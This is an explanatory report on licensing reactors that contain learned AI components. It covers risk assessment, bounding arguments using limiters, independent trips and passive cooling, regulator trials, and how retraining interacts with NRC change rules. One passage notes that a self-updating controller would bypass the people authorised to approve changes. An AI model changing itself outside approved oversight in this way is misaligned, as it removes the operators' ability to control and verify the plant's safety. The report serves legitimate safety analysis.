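Bao and colleagues conclude that common-cause software failures barely affect the trip system, because it is highly redundant and its digital parts are reliable. Yet they estimate the probability of software failing in all the logic processors at once at 0.000106, more than 80 times the failure probability of the whole trip system. The system's low failure probability must therefore depend on other ways of ordering a shutdown. If those relied on the same faulty software, the system's failure probability could be far higher.

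All these numbers are for conventional software, because Bao and colleagues did not apply PRADIC to a learned component. Language models also drafted hazard analyses for the 2024 report, but those analyses covered conventional systems.

DARE is the part of the laboratory's work that deals directly with a learned component, but it doesn't yet supply a number for a PRA. When the researchers tried to turn its scores into a standard reliability curve, the curve was erratic and fell with use, although software does not wear out. A second formula avoided both problems, but they consider its result only a preliminary estimate.

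### Simulating the plant and controller together

Dynamic PRA replaces the fixed event tree with a simulation of the plant and its controller. Whenever a chance event such as a sensor sticking could happen, the program splits the run into one copy for each outcome and assigns each copy a probability. It then continues every copy, and the analyst adds up the probabilities of the copies that end in damage.

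The method suits errors that build up through feedback. The program can run the frozen model inside the simulation, so analysts don't have to decide in advance how the model will fail. However, the number of runs grows quickly. Splitting every run in two at twenty points produces more than a million runs. If each lasted 200 seconds, like NAMAC's simulated accidents, a hundred machines working in real time would need about 24 days. Analysts can save time by dropping very improbable runs, but they may drop one that matters.

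The NRC published studies of dynamic methods for digital controls in 2007 and 2009, but they covered only conventional software. The NAMAC tests ran learned models with a simulated plant but did not assign probabilities to the accidents. Combining the two approaches looks feasible for a small system, but the results would still depend on the simulator.

### Uncertain numbers and missing scenarios

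A PRA can account for an uncertain number. For the gas-cooled reactor's backup cooling system, the analyst can calculate the sequence's frequency with each of the earlier failure figures and report a range from 0.0000165 to 0.000165 a year.

Suppose the learned controller also overheats the core when operators restart one pump while another is under repair, and that this would happen 0.0005 times a year. If nobody has thought of this sequence, it adds nothing to the calculated risk, even though it is three times as frequent as the upper figure for the known sequence. Better data on the backup would narrow the range for the known sequence but would not correct the omission.

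An analyst can sometimes avoid listing every cause of failure by assuming that a component never works, as the NRC's policy on digital common-cause failure allows. This assumption covers every reason the component might fail to act. Harmful actions are harder to cover this way, because each one may start a different accident.

Bao and colleagues acknowledge that digital failures may start scenarios that nobody has analysed. Their own calculation added digital failures to the generic plant's existing event trees, so it could change the frequencies of known sequences but could not reveal new ones.

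### Does defence in depth cover the missing scenarios?

Defenders of risk-informed licensing can reply that no PRA is complete, which is why defence in depth exists. The 2020 review of road-vehicle safety similarly argues for diverse layers because they protect against gaps in knowledge as well as common-cause failures.

The reply is strong when the layers are independent. Suppose an unforeseen event happens once in 1,000 years and the plant has two layers of protection, each of which fails 1 time in 100. Both layers then fail in the same event about once in 10 million years, and the plant has this protection even if the analyst did not predict the event.

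Both layers can fail together if they act on the same learned temperature estimate. An event that nobody foresaw is probably missing from the training data too, so the estimate is most likely to be wrong in the events that defence in depth is supposed to cover. If it is wrong half the time in such events, and a wrong estimate disables both layers, the plant loses both about once in 2,000 years, which is 5,000 times as often as when the layers don't share an estimate.

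Engineers can miss that two layers of protection depend on the same learned model. An operator who backs up an automatic system may rely on a display driven by the same model as that system. One maintenance model may set the test schedule for both a cooling system and its backup. A developer may use one learned surrogate to choose the settings for two separate protection systems, neither of which contains a learned component.

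An applicant could appear to satisfy the ban on exclusive reliance in section 53.250(c) by naming two features that both depend on one model. Considering common systems and interactions, as Part 53 requires, should reveal a shared sensor or computer, but a plant drawing may not show that two models were trained on the same flawed data.

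## Can a plant be licensed without trusting its learned component?

If an applicant cannot estimate how often a learned component will fail, or list all the ways it might, the applicant can instead assume that the component fails whenever failure would do harm, and show that the rest of the plant still meets the safety criteria. Engineers call this a bounding argument because it replaces an unknown value with the worst possible one. If the argument succeeds, reviewers don't have to judge whether the training data were good or how the model behaves on unfamiliar inputs.

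Licensing a plant without trusting its learned component means assuming that the component may fail to help and may do active harm. Part 53 already requires the first assumption for any learned component outside the safety-related (SR) class, because such a component gets no credit in the deterministic analysis of design-basis accidents. Active harm is harder to address because a controller might send any command at any moment. Engineers therefore use conventional equipment to limit what the model can do, then analyse the worst it could still do.

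### Equipment that contains a bad controller

The simplest such equipment is a limiter, which may be a few lines of ordinary code or a mechanical stop between the controller and the plant. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy's report for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), gives as examples capping an output at a maximum value and physically preventing a valve from opening too far. The analyst then only has to show that everything the limiter permits is safe, without predicting what the model will do. Adelard expects this to work mainly for simple outputs, because every combination of permitted values has to be safe.

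For example, the simulated Holos-Quad reactor has eight control drums. If each drum could take ten positions, there would be 100 million combinations, and a cap on total power might still allow some that overheat one side of the core. A limiter that forces the drums to turn together leaves only ten combinations, but it also stops the controller from evening out the power across the core, which may be one reason for having the controller. How fast commands can change also needs a limit, because the controller could otherwise swing back and forth between two permitted values.

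An independent trip system has its own sensors, power supply and logic, and the controller must not be able to change its limits or block its signal. The trip system also has to measure any quantity the controller could push to an unsafe level. A system that measures only total power would miss overheating on one side of the core.

A simpler backup controller can take over before the plant needs a trip. In a hypothetical example, suppose power must stay below 110 per cent, the limiter lets it rise by at most 1 percentage point a second, and the monitor and backup together need 4.5 seconds to stop a rise. The monitor must then switch to the backup at 105.5 per cent or earlier. An engineer can calculate this threshold without knowing anything about the model.

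Adelard doubts that a conventional backup will often be available, because a developer who could write one would probably have used it instead of a learned component. This objection is strong for a model that interprets images but weaker for reactor power, which PID controllers already regulate adequately. A learned controller offers closer tracking of demand or less wear, which a plant can do without for a while. In the earlier experiment that added a learned signal to a PID controller, the PID controller kept the system stable when the signal stuck or disappeared.

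The backup also needs a reliable signal for when to take over. Some monitors look for unfamiliar inputs, but Adelard advises against relying on them heavily. Others use an estimate of confidence in the model's answer. This estimate usually comes from the model being checked, and Adelard says nobody should treat it as a probability. A bounding argument is safer if the monitor checks only the commands and the plant's state.

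The last defence is passive heat removal. Just after a shutdown, the fuel still produces about 6 or 7 per cent of its full-power heat, and a passive system carries this away through the natural circulation of air or coolant. If the system has no pumps or valves, the controller cannot switch it off. The controller can still affect the conditions in which passive cooling starts, for example by running the reactor too hot for an hour beforehand. The analysis therefore has to start from the worst state that the limiter and trip system allow.

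### A worked example

Suppose a learned controller upsets the plant once a year, badly enough to damage the fuel if nothing intervenes. Suppose also that the independent trip fails once in 10,000 demands and passive cooling fails once in 1,000. (These figures are invented.) Both would fail during the same upset 1 × 0.0001 × 0.001 = 0.0000001 times a year, or once in 10 million years.

The multiplication assumes that either defence is enough on its own. Passive cooling can protect the fuel after a failed trip only if the chain reaction dies down by itself as the fuel heats up. In a reactor without this feedback, a failed trip alone could cause damage.

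Suppose that 1 per cent of the upsets come from a faulty sensor that also feeds the trip system. The false reading leads the controller to raise the power, and the trip system receives the same reading and does not act. Only passive cooling then protects the fuel, so these upsets damage it 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 times a year. The other 99 per cent add about 0.0000001. The total is roughly 1 in 100,000 a year, a hundred times the earlier figure.

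The table places every outcome on the NEI 18-04 frequency scale, along with the target dose at that frequency.

| Outcome of the upset | Separate sensors, per year | Target dose | Shared sensor in 1% of upsets, per year | Target dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip works | 1 | 0.1 rem | 0.99 | 0.1 rem |
| Trip fails, passive cooling works | 0.0001 | 25 rem | 0.01 | 1 rem |
| Both fail | 0.0000001 | Below the scale | 0.00001 | About 110 rem |

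With separate sensors, the double failure is expected less than once in 2 million years, which is below the frequency range of the rarest NEI 18-04 event category. With the shared sensor, it becomes a beyond-design-basis event, and the applicant has to compare its dose with the target. The event in the middle row, a failed trip in which passive cooling still works, could be an even bigger problem. Sharing the sensor raises its expected frequency from once in 10,000 years to about once a century, which lowers its dose target from 25 rem to 1 rem.

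A more reliable trip system would hardly help. If the trip failed once in 100,000 demands instead of once in 10,000, the total for the shared-sensor plant would fall by less than 1 per cent, because the trip cannot detect the upsets that account for nearly all of it. A better controller would help more. If it upset the plant only once in ten years, the total would fall to 1 in a million. But a plant with separate sensors reaches the same total with a controller that upsets it ten times a year. In this example, giving the trip its own sensor lowers the total as much as making the controller a hundred times more reliable.

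A sensor is only one possible link. The shared maintenance models and surrogates described earlier could have a similar effect.

The rate of upsets is the one number in the calculation that still depends on the controller, but an applicant can bound it too. If every upset shuts the reactor down and restarting takes at least a day, there can be no more than 365 upsets a year. Even at that rate, with separate sensors, the double failure would happen about once in 27,000 years, which is still in the beyond-design-basis category. A more practical approach is an operating rule that staff disconnect the controller after one upset and use the backup for the rest of the year. If staff follow the rule, the rate stays at or below one upset a year, however bad the model is.

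### Where the argument stops working

An applicant who assumes that a component always fails cannot also claim that it helps. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), a companion report for ONR, suggests a learned trip with a conventional system behind it as a possible application. Suppose an applicant takes the plant with separate sensors and adds a learned trip that works 99 times in 100. Three failures are now needed instead of two, and if the learned trip fails independently, the true frequency of all three falls to 1 in a billion, from 1 in 10 million for the original two. The bounding argument still gives 1 in 10 million because it assumes that the learned trip always fails. To claim the improvement, the applicant would need about 300 failure-free tests and evidence that the two trips do not fail together.

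Some of the most commercially valuable uses of AI depend on taking credit for the learned component in the safety analysis. For example, an operator may want to use a learned monitor to justify running the reactor closer to its limits, which means relying on the monitor to be right.

The argument also fails if no independent protection remains when the learned component behaves as badly as it can. Without passive cooling, the plant in the example would damage its fuel once in 10,000 years from this cause alone. For a water-cooled reactor, that would already miss the NRC's core damage objective for the whole plant. The applicant could respond that the controller will upset the plant only once in a century, but demonstrating that from operating experience would take about 300 reactor-years without an upset. The case would then depend on the quality of the model again.

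A related problem is that no sensor can check NAMAC's estimate of the fuel's centre temperature. A conventional monitor can only apply a cruder limit to the temperature of the surrounding sodium, and that limit would need enough margin to allow for the highest fuel temperature consistent with each sodium reading.

Even harmless upsets are expensive, because each trip interrupts electricity sales and heats and cools the equipment abruptly. A controller that added one unexpected trip a year would roughly triple the number of unexpected trips at a typical US reactor. Adelard points out that an AI system with no safety role can raise risk by failing often or giving many false alarms, because this strains other plant systems and operators. An analyst should therefore check whether the trip system would still fail only once in 10,000 demands if it had to act far more often than its designers expected.

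A British operator must also justify choosing AI over the alternatives, because British law requires it to reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable. Adelard observes that a random number generator with safe limits on its output would pass a pure bounding test. Section 53.220 requires a plant to meet risk objectives, so a US applicant with a well-bounded controller probably would not have to show that it performs better than a conventional one.

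### The principles that three regulators share

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), which the NRC published with the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) and the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), supports much of this reasoning. It classifies uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the system has. In the most demanding category, failure could significantly affect safety and people may not have time to check the output before the plant acts on it. The regulators mention AI-optimised control and protection as possible examples. Such a system must either work properly or have more robust equipment around it to deal with its failures, and a bounding argument relies on that equipment.

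The regulators prefer to license a plant without trusting its learned component because they think no method exists to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail. That is too strong as a general statement, since testing can support modest claims about a frozen model, but it is close to right for rare accidents. The regulators conclude that confidence may have to come from the system's architecture. If conventional equipment limits the model's inputs and outputs, people can trust the whole system without trusting the model.

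The regulators also recommend simplicity. Nuclear engineering standards favour the simplest technology that will do the job, and the regulators suggest pairing AI with such technology so that unknown failures cannot cause harm. They say it is sometimes better to leave the AI out. They acknowledge that conventional equipment cannot always prevent the consequences of a failure, and that some consequences may be serious enough to make AI very hard to justify.

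The regulators still expect an applicant to study the model, and they warn that an AI failure may spread through a plant in unexpected ways. A bounding argument doesn't require the probability of each failure, but it requires a complete list of the ways the component can affect the plant, some of which are easy to miss. In the regulators' example, an AI system analyses maintenance records and recommends doing less work on the turbine. The turbine then trips more often, the reactor trips with it, and the protection system has to act more often than it should. This AI system sends no commands to the reactor, yet it raises the rate of upsets, which is the first number in the worked example.

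The paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, so an applicant cannot satisfy Part 53 by citing it, and acceptance by one of the three regulators does not bind the others. It is still useful evidence of how NRC staff think, especially since there is little else to consult. Dennis (2025), one of the paper's main authors at the NRC, reports in the presentation *Artificial Intelligence Preparedness* that existing AI standards from professional societies do not readily address the gaps the agency has found in its own framework. The three regulators think nuclear standards specific to AI are unlikely to arrive soon. In the meantime, they suggest starting from existing nuclear standards, finding where these do not fit, and covering the gaps with other measures, including conventional systems.

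### Writing the argument as a safety case

A safety case is a structured written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. One common format divides it into claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. Part 53 does not require this format, but a bounding argument fits it well. For the controller in the worked example, the top claim would be that the plant meets its safety criteria whatever the controller does. The claims beneath it might be these:

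| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The limiter keeps every command within a stated range | Design records and tests of conventional code or hardware |
| The plant meets its dose limits and risk objectives under the worst commands in that range | Accident analysis with qualified computer codes |
| Nothing that upsets the plant through the controller can also disable the trip or passive cooling | Tracing of sensors, power supplies, software, maintenance tools and design data |
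| Upsets are no more frequent than the analysis assumes | Operating records and the rule for disconnecting the controller |

No claim in the table is about the model's accuracy, but the limiter now matters a great deal. An applicant who relies on it for a risk-significant function would probably have to class it as NSRSS, or as SR if the design-basis accident analysis depends on it. The applicant now has to prove claims about equipment that engineers know how to test and for which they often have failure records.

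The third claim is the hardest to support because the applicant must show that no link exists. Even an applicant who tries to trace every sensor, cable and program can overlook a shared one. A reviewer might reasonably ask for the calculation with 1 per cent of upsets shared, as in the worked example, even when the applicant has found no link.

### Trials in 2025 and 2026

Regulators have started to test arguments of this kind on learned components, though so far mostly on paper. Between September 2025 and March 2026, ONR led a trial with other British regulators and four nuclear companies. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes how the participants wrote mock assurance cases for frozen models that inspect welds and characterise nuclear waste. The cases claimed that the requirements for a system are well enough defined, that the system meets them at the start, and that it will continue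 to meet them.

One of the waste systems uses a camera and a learned model to pick out particular items, which people now do by eye. A conventional detector then checks the radioactivity of the items the model picks. The model finds about 80 per cent of the items it should, while the existing manual process has made no errors in assigning waste to a category.

The detector is a good example of an independent check, since it measures gamma rays instead of interpreting an image. But if it checks only the items the model selects, it can catch wrong selections but not misses. If operators treat overlooked items as the more radioactive category by default, a miss wastes expensive storage space, whereas treating them as the less radioactive category puts dangerous waste in the wrong place. A bounding argument would assume that the model misses everything, and would work only if overlooked items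 default to the more radioactive category or the detector checks every item.

The weld system relies more on its model, which sorts X-ray images into defective and clear. A qualified radiographer examines every serious defect the model reports but only a sample of the cleared images. The target is to detect at least 90 per cent of serious defects, with 95 per cent confidence. If the model misses 1 serious defect in 10 and the radiographer samples 1 cleared image in 10 (an invented figure), 9 of every 100 serious defects get through, rising to 90 if the model clears them all. The model is bounded only if other layers of protection can tolerate that many bad welds.

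ONR found no fundamental reason why either approach would be incompatible with existing British regulation. It said this was not a formal regulatory position, and that whether the systems could meet the requirements would depend on their detailed design. No company has obtained permission to use a system because of this finding. ONR also reports signs that a suitable architecture may make it possible to demonstrate adequate safety for some systems that contain AI.

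RegLab, an international project run by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), reached a similar view about monitoring. The NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* lists the NRC among the project's supporters. Participants examined a hypothetical AI system that looks for anomalies in live plant data. They concluded that being able to explain the system's output is not enough where the safety stakes are high, and that defence in depth remains essential.

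They also considered using such a system to justify running a plant closer to its limits, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026). For this use, they wanted diverse and redundant barriers, and suggested checking the AI's output against fixed rules or a physics model. That goes beyond a bounding argument, because the operator would act on the AI's output once the second system agreed with it. The value of the check depends on the two systems not making the same mistakes. Shared mistakes are a real concern if the physics model also generated the AI's training data.

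A second RegLab exercise, in May 2026, covered AI agents that plan maintenance, both under human supervision and fully autonomously. OECD NEA's *AI and nuclear safety in focus during RegLab Deep Dive Workshop* (2026) promised a public report on the findings. This use of AI resembles the three regulators' turbine example, in which the AI causes harm without controlling anything.

Unlike these exercises, the July 2026 trial at Purdue's PUR-1 involved a controller that moves a reactor's rods. The trial had a separate auxiliary rod and independent safety systems, which are the main features of a bounding argument. A power reactor would also need passive cooling, which hardly mattered at PUR-1, and evidence that no action by the controller could impair that cooling.

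## What happens when a learned component changes after licensing?

Test results and bounding arguments describe a plant as it was when the NRC licensed it, but the plant may then run for 40 years. During that time, equipment wears, engineers replace parts, and the developer of a learned component will probably want to improve the model. Part 53 has rules for keeping the safety case up to date, but they suit pumps and procedures better than they suit trained models.

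### How the evidence goes out of date

A frozen model still responds to each test input as it did in testing, but the mix of inputs it receives may change as the plant ages. In the earlier example of a learned trip element, a small rise in the share of fast accidents nearly tripled the failure probability. A sticking valve could cause a similar shift with no change to the model.

A retrained model is in effect a new component. The developer may keep the same network structure and most of the training data, but every parameter can change, so the old version's test record doesn't apply to the new one.

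If a model learns in service, its test results apply only until the first update. Suppose a load-following controller makes 1,000 power changes a year and updates itself every week. Each version makes about 19 power changes before the next replaces it. Nineteen changes without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 7, at 95 per cent confidence. New training can also make a network worse at things it learned earlier, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Plant data are mostly routine, so the network is likely to lose the ability to handle rare conditions.

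### Upkeep when nobody changes the model

Subpart I of Part 53 determines which changes need the NRC's approval. eCFR's *Updating licensing-basis information and determining the need for NRC approval* defines a change as a modification, addition or removal that affects a design feature, the way its functions are controlled, or an evaluation showing that those functions work. Ordinary wear doesn't meet this definition, so a frozen model can become unsuitable for its plant as equipment wears without triggering the approval rules.

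The operating rules in Subpart F partly fill this gap. In the eCFR text, Section 53.715 requires the company to monitor SR and NSRSS equipment and correct any that misses its performance goals. The company must also review the monitoring at least every 24 months, using experience from other plants where practical.

SR equipment also has technical specifications, which are binding operating limits attached to the licence. They set the lowest acceptable performance and the tests that confirm it. If the equipment falls short, the company must shut the plant down or take a remedial action that the specifications permit. A useful test of a frozen model needs fresh readings and an independent measurement of the right answer. Feeding in stored readings and comparing the outputs with earlier ones would reveal a damaged processor or the wrong version of the model. However, an undamaged model would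 pass that test for 40 years, even if the plant no longer produced readings like the stored ones.

Section 53.450(c), in eCFR's *Analysis requirements*, also requires an update to the PRA or SRE at least every five years to reflect matters such as modifications and plant performance data. That interval may be reasonable for a valve's failure rate, but a company that retrained a model every month would install 60 versions in that time.

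Replacing a sensor that feeds a frozen model may count as a change. An engineer may regard the new sensor as equivalent because it has the same range and accuracy, but the model may respond differently to its noise or delay. The evaluation of the new sensor therefore has to cover the model's response too.

### Detecting drift

One way to detect drift is to track the errors between the model's outputs and later measurements. A basic control chart raises an alarm when a single error is more than three standard deviations from the usual average. A cumulative-sum chart adds up smaller errors in the same direction, so it detects a lasting shift sooner. The figures below are standard results for independent errors that follow a bell curve.

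| Method | Average checks between false alarms | Average checks to detect a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Basic control chart | 370 | 44 |
| Cumulative-sum chart, usual settings | 465 | 10 |

With one check a day, the cumulative-sum chart would detect the shift in about ten days and raise about 0.8 false alarms a year. If real drift began once every two years, about 60 per cent of the alarms would be false. Checking every second would not speed up detection proportionately, because readings taken so close together are not independent.

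Another approach is to check whether the inputs still resemble the training data, as Idaho National Laboratory's DARE method does. In the hotter simulated accidents, DARE rejected every wrong estimate but also about 59 per cent of the correct ones, a very high false-alarm rate for equipment that operators rely on.

A model's outputs can't be compared with measurements if no sensor measures the quantity, as with fuel temperature in NAMAC. Even a good drift detector can't show how plant ageing would affect the model's response to an accident that has not happened.

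### When a new version needs approval

Whether a retrained model needs approval depends first on how the company described the original model in its final safety analysis report, the official account of the plant and its safety case. Part 53 defines the facility described in that report to include the equipment, its performance requirements and the evaluations showing that it works. If the report relies on tests of version 1 of the model, installing version 2 affects the described facility even though the hardware is the same.

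Retraining a learned component is only weakly comparable to recalibrating a sensor, because retraining produces new behaviour instead of restoring a known standard. A company might still use the comparison to call retraining maintenance.

Section 53.1550 lets the company make a change without prior approval if the change meets eight criteria and does not alter the technical specifications. In the earlier example of a trip based on estimated fuel temperature, the trip point could be no higher than 672°C. If a retrained model's worst error were 2°C larger, the trip point would have to fall to 670°C. The company would need a licence amendment if the technical specifications listed 672°C.

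A license amendment normally involves a 30-day public comment period, so a company that needed an amendment for each monthly retraining would always have an application pending. The NRC can act faster if delay would force a shutdown or a cut in power, but not if the company caused the emergency by applying late.

### Comparison with the older test

Plants licensed under Parts 50 and 52 evaluate changes under section 50.59, *Changes, tests, and experiments* (eCFR). In June 2026, the NRC issued Regulatory Guide 1.261, which endorses an industry alternative for plants that used the NEI 18-04 method under those parts, NEI's *Technology Inclusive Risk Informed Change Evaluation (TIRICE)* (2024). According to the Federal Register notice, these plants' safety cases depend so heavily on a PRA that the 50.59 criteria may not readily apply. To use TIRICE, a company needs an exemption from section 50.59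 and a matching licence condition.

The table shows which changes need prior approval under each test.

| Effect of the change | Section 50.59 | Regulatory Guide 1.261 method | Section 53.1550 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents become more frequent | More than a minimal increase | An event exceeds the frequency-consequence target or becomes risk-significant, or total risk exceeds its limit | A sequence exceeds its evaluation criteria or becomes risk-significant, or total risk exceeds its objective |
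| Equipment malfunctions | More than minimally likelier or more harmful, or a different result | The malfunction makes the equipment risk-significant | No separate criterion |
| New accidents | Any accident of a different type | A new design-basis accident or risk-significant event | A new design-basis accident or newly risk-significant sequence |
| Weaker defence in depth | No separate criterion | The overall judgment of adequacy changes | More than a minimal decrease |
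| Equipment changes class | No separate criterion | Into or out of the SR class | Out of the SR class |

The row on malfunctions matters most for learned components because a retrained model may fail less often but in a new way, for example by holding its last command instead of dropping to zero. Under section 50.59, a malfunction with a different result can require approval however rare it is, whereas under section 53.1550 it matters only through its effects on accidents, risk, defence in depth or classification.

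The last row is a smaller gap in Part 53 than it appears, because moving a model into the SR class would require new technical specifications and therefore an amendment.

In the draft of Regulatory Guide 1.261, *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Risk-Informed Change Evaluation* (2025), NRC staff expected Part 53 to allow the industry method without exemptions. The final criteria in section 53.1550 are similar but not identical, so a company using Part 53 would still have to check each one. The staff also warned that companies would need other controls, such as a reliability assurance programme, to keep equipment as reliable as the safety case assumes.

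### A controller that is better on average

Suppose the load-following controller's 1,000 power changes a year include one unusual transient, such as a sharp fall in demand followed by a quick return to full power. The developer retrains the model on recent plant data. The protection system fails 1 time in 1,000. (All figures are invented.)

| Measure | Old version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
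| Average error in routine changes | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Average error in the unusual transient | 2% | 12% |
| Average error overall | 1.00% | 0.81% |
| Dangerous overshoots in the unusual transient | 1 in 50 | 1 in 5 |
| Overshoot with failed protection, per year | 0.00002 | 0.0002 |

The average error falls by almost a fifth, but the dangerous sequence becomes ten times as frequent. The unusual transient adds only about 0.01 percentage points to the new average, so nobody would notice the problem from that figure.

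Suppose the sequence exposes a person at the site boundary to 10 rem, and the company uses the NEI 18-04 target as its evaluation criterion. As in the earlier supervisory controller example, the target falls to about 15 rem, so the sequence still passes. If the company had already identified the sequence as risk-significant, the retraining doesn't change that classification. Total plant risk may also remain within its objective.

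The outcome under two other criteria is less certain. The sequence has moved into the category from which the NEI 18-04 method derives design-basis accidents, so the company would have to show that an existing accident analysis covers it. A reviewer could also argue that defence in depth has weakened by more than a minimal amount, because the controller is now ten times as likely to require the protection system to act. If the company prevailed on both points, it could install the new version without asking the NRC. Section 50.59, by contrast, would clearly require approval for a tenfold increase in the frequency of an accident already in the safety analysis report.

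The Part 53 approach is defensible because it lets a company use safety margin that the NRC has already accepted. But it depends on the company knowing that the retrained model overshoots dangerously in 1 in 5 unusual transients. A random test set of 1,000 power changes would contain about one unusual transient, and the model would have roughly an 80 per cent chance of handling it without a dangerous overshoot. To show that the new version is no worse than the old one, which overshoots dangerously in 1 in 50, the developer would need 149 unusual transients without a dangerous overshoot. The plant would take 149 years to produce that many, so the developer would need a simulator.

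The developer should also run both versions on the same cases and examine any that only the new version fails. If the old version fails 10 cases in 1,000 and the new one fails 5, the score has improved. But all five could be new failures that the event trees and operating procedures don't cover.

Under the industry method, the problem could be missed even earlier, at the initial screening step. NEI allows a company to skip the full evaluation if a change has no adverse effect on design functions, and someone looking only at the average error might conclude that retraining had none.

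### Small changes that add up

Under section 53.1550, the company compares each new version with the plant as earlier changes have left it. The limits on total risk stay fixed, but a series of minimal decreases in defence in depth could add up to a serious one. The company must therefore report the cumulative effect on its safety margins when it updates the safety analysis report, at least every 24 months. It must also keep a written evaluation of each change and send the NRC a summary at least as often. A company that retrained the component monthly could install 24 versions between reports.

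The NRC has proposed numerical limits for section 50.59 as well. ACRS's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the agency's outside panel of experts, puts the limit on an increase in core damage frequency at 5 in 10 million a year. If the controller in the example were at a water-cooled plant and the sequence damaged the core, retraining would raise that frequency by 0.00018 a year, 360 times the limit. The panel noted that using a PRA in this way raises questions about the PRA's quality and uncertainties, and about the effect of updating it after approval.

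The proposal does not appear to have been in force by late October, when the NRC finalised a different rule. Hale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*, described that rule as the first major reactor rule completed under the same executive order.

### Learning in service

A controller that updated itself every hour would change 8,760 times a year. If each update counted as a change to the described facility, the company would need thousands of written evaluations. Section 53.710(b) also requires the company to identify who may change the configuration of equipment and to get each change approved by every affected part of the organisation. Software that changes its own parameters would bypass both the people authorised to make changes and those who must approve them.

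A company could instead describe the learning process in its safety analysis report and argue that updates within stated limits don't change the facility as described there. It would then have to show that every version the process could produce is acceptable. This looks feasible only when a limiter, an independent trip and passive cooling keep the plant safe whatever the controller does.

A simpler solution is to let a copy of the model learn without controlling anything. From time to time, engineers freeze the copy, test it and decide whether to install it. The plant still benefits from new data, and the company has a fixed version to evaluate.

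### Approving the update process in advance

The Food and Drug Administration already accepts advance plans for changes to medical devices, under a law passed in 2022. A manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

Part 53 may allow something similar. Section 53.1565 permits changes to the plant as described in programme documents if they conform to a document that the NRC reviewed and approved with the licence or an amendment, and if they do not require new technical specifications or an exemption. A model update plan could be such a document. But if the model also appears in the safety analysis report, updates might still have to satisfy section 53.1550, because the exception in that section is for more specific regulations, and an approved plan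 is not a regulation. A company could ask for an exemption and a licence condition, as companies are expected to do under Regulatory Guide 1.261 to use the industry's alternative to section 50.59.

The NRC has proposed a comparable arrangement for analysis methods. According to ANS's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, companies that adopted an acceptable programme for verification, validation and assessing uncertainty could make some changes without the NRC review now required. This would suit a learned surrogate used in safety analysis better than it would suit a controller. For a controller, an applicant would have to draft a plan without a dedicated NRC guide.

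A sensible plan might allow new parameters but not new inputs or a new network structure. It would require tests on both rare and routine transients, a trial in which the new version doesn't control the plant, and a quick way to restore the old version. It would also have to limit how often the developer can try again. If each monthly candidate fails 1 in 50 unusual transients and has to pass 149 new ones, any one candidate has about a 5 per cent chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the year's 12 passes is about 46 per cent. Requiring 272 tests per candidate would reduce the yearly chance to about 5 per cent.

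## Do other licensing routes now offer the same freedom?

A company can put a learned controller in a reactor without using Part 53 by applying under Part 50 or 52 and asking for exemptions. The NRC has proposed two more sets of changes that would make this easier. One of them, a rule for microreactors, may go further than Part 53 on autonomous operation. Neither proposal was final by late October 2026, so Part 53 was still the only route in force that allowed automatic load following and flexible crews without exemptions, though that may soon change.

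### Who plans to use Part 53

No company appears to have filed a Part 53 application as of early December 2026, so there is no Part 53 safety case yet that could include a learned component. When the Commission approved the rule in March, an NRC official told Nuclear News that several developers had already expressed interest. A few have since made their plans public.

Saltfoss, a Danish company formerly called Seaborg, wants to put molten-salt reactors on barges. It has told the NRC that it intends to begin pre-application talks and expects to submit a plan for them in the first quarter of 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *Saltfoss targets US licensing for floating power plant* (2026). Saltfoss believes it will be the first developer licensed under Part 53. Thorium Atomics of Toronto is slightly further along. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the NRC has given its Tesseract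 reactor a project number and a manager. AMPERA (2026), a Florida start-up, wrote to the NRC in February about a microreactor in a shipping container and announced its licensing plans days after the Commission approved Part 53.

Pre-application talks commit a company to very little, and any of the three could still choose another route. The Saltfoss announcement doesn't mention AI, but it describes a reactor that shuts down and drains by gravity, without an operator or outside power. If the finished design works that way, it would be a good candidate for the bounding argument described earlier, because a bad controller would have few ways to harm the public.

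### Why other developers use the older rules

Timing explains much of this. Developers who were ready to apply before 2026 could choose only Part 50 or Part 52, and some of them have done well.

In November 2026 the NRC issued a construction permit for Long Mott, a plant in Texas with four of X-energy's gas-cooled Xe-100 reactors. The agency reviewed the application with the Licensing Modernization Project method from NEI 18-04 and kept to an 18-month schedule, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Issues First High-Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years* (2026). NRC officials hope for 18 months or less under Part 53, so an applicant using the older rules and the same risk method has already matched the upper end of that range. The comparison makes the older route look a little better than it is, because a construction permit doesn't allow the company to run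 the plant and can precede the final design. The NRC may not examine the details of the control system until the company applies for an operating licence.

In March 2024, TerraPower also applied for a construction permit for its sodium-cooled Natrium reactor. It told Utility Dive that Part 53 might be an option for future customers. Oklo chose a combined licence under Part 52 for its Aurora reactor. An analyst at Zacks, an investment research firm, says this lets Oklo reuse its safety and design documents at later sites, though the company may explain its choice differently.

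Habit may also keep companies away from Part 53. In a September 2026 report excerpted by Nucleation Capital (2026), Sam Rieck and N. Prasad Kadambi argue that applicants see Part 53 as one more procedure with unfamiliar section numbers. For anyone who sees it that way, they write, "the rational move is to stay with the framework you know". They think this wastes the rule's flexibility, and they want AI agents to do the laborious analysis that a performance-based application needs. Nucleation Capital has an interest in this view, since its page also describes a venture that aims to speed up adoption of Part 53. Their explanation is still plausible, because a first applicant bears the cost of finding out what the NRC will accept.

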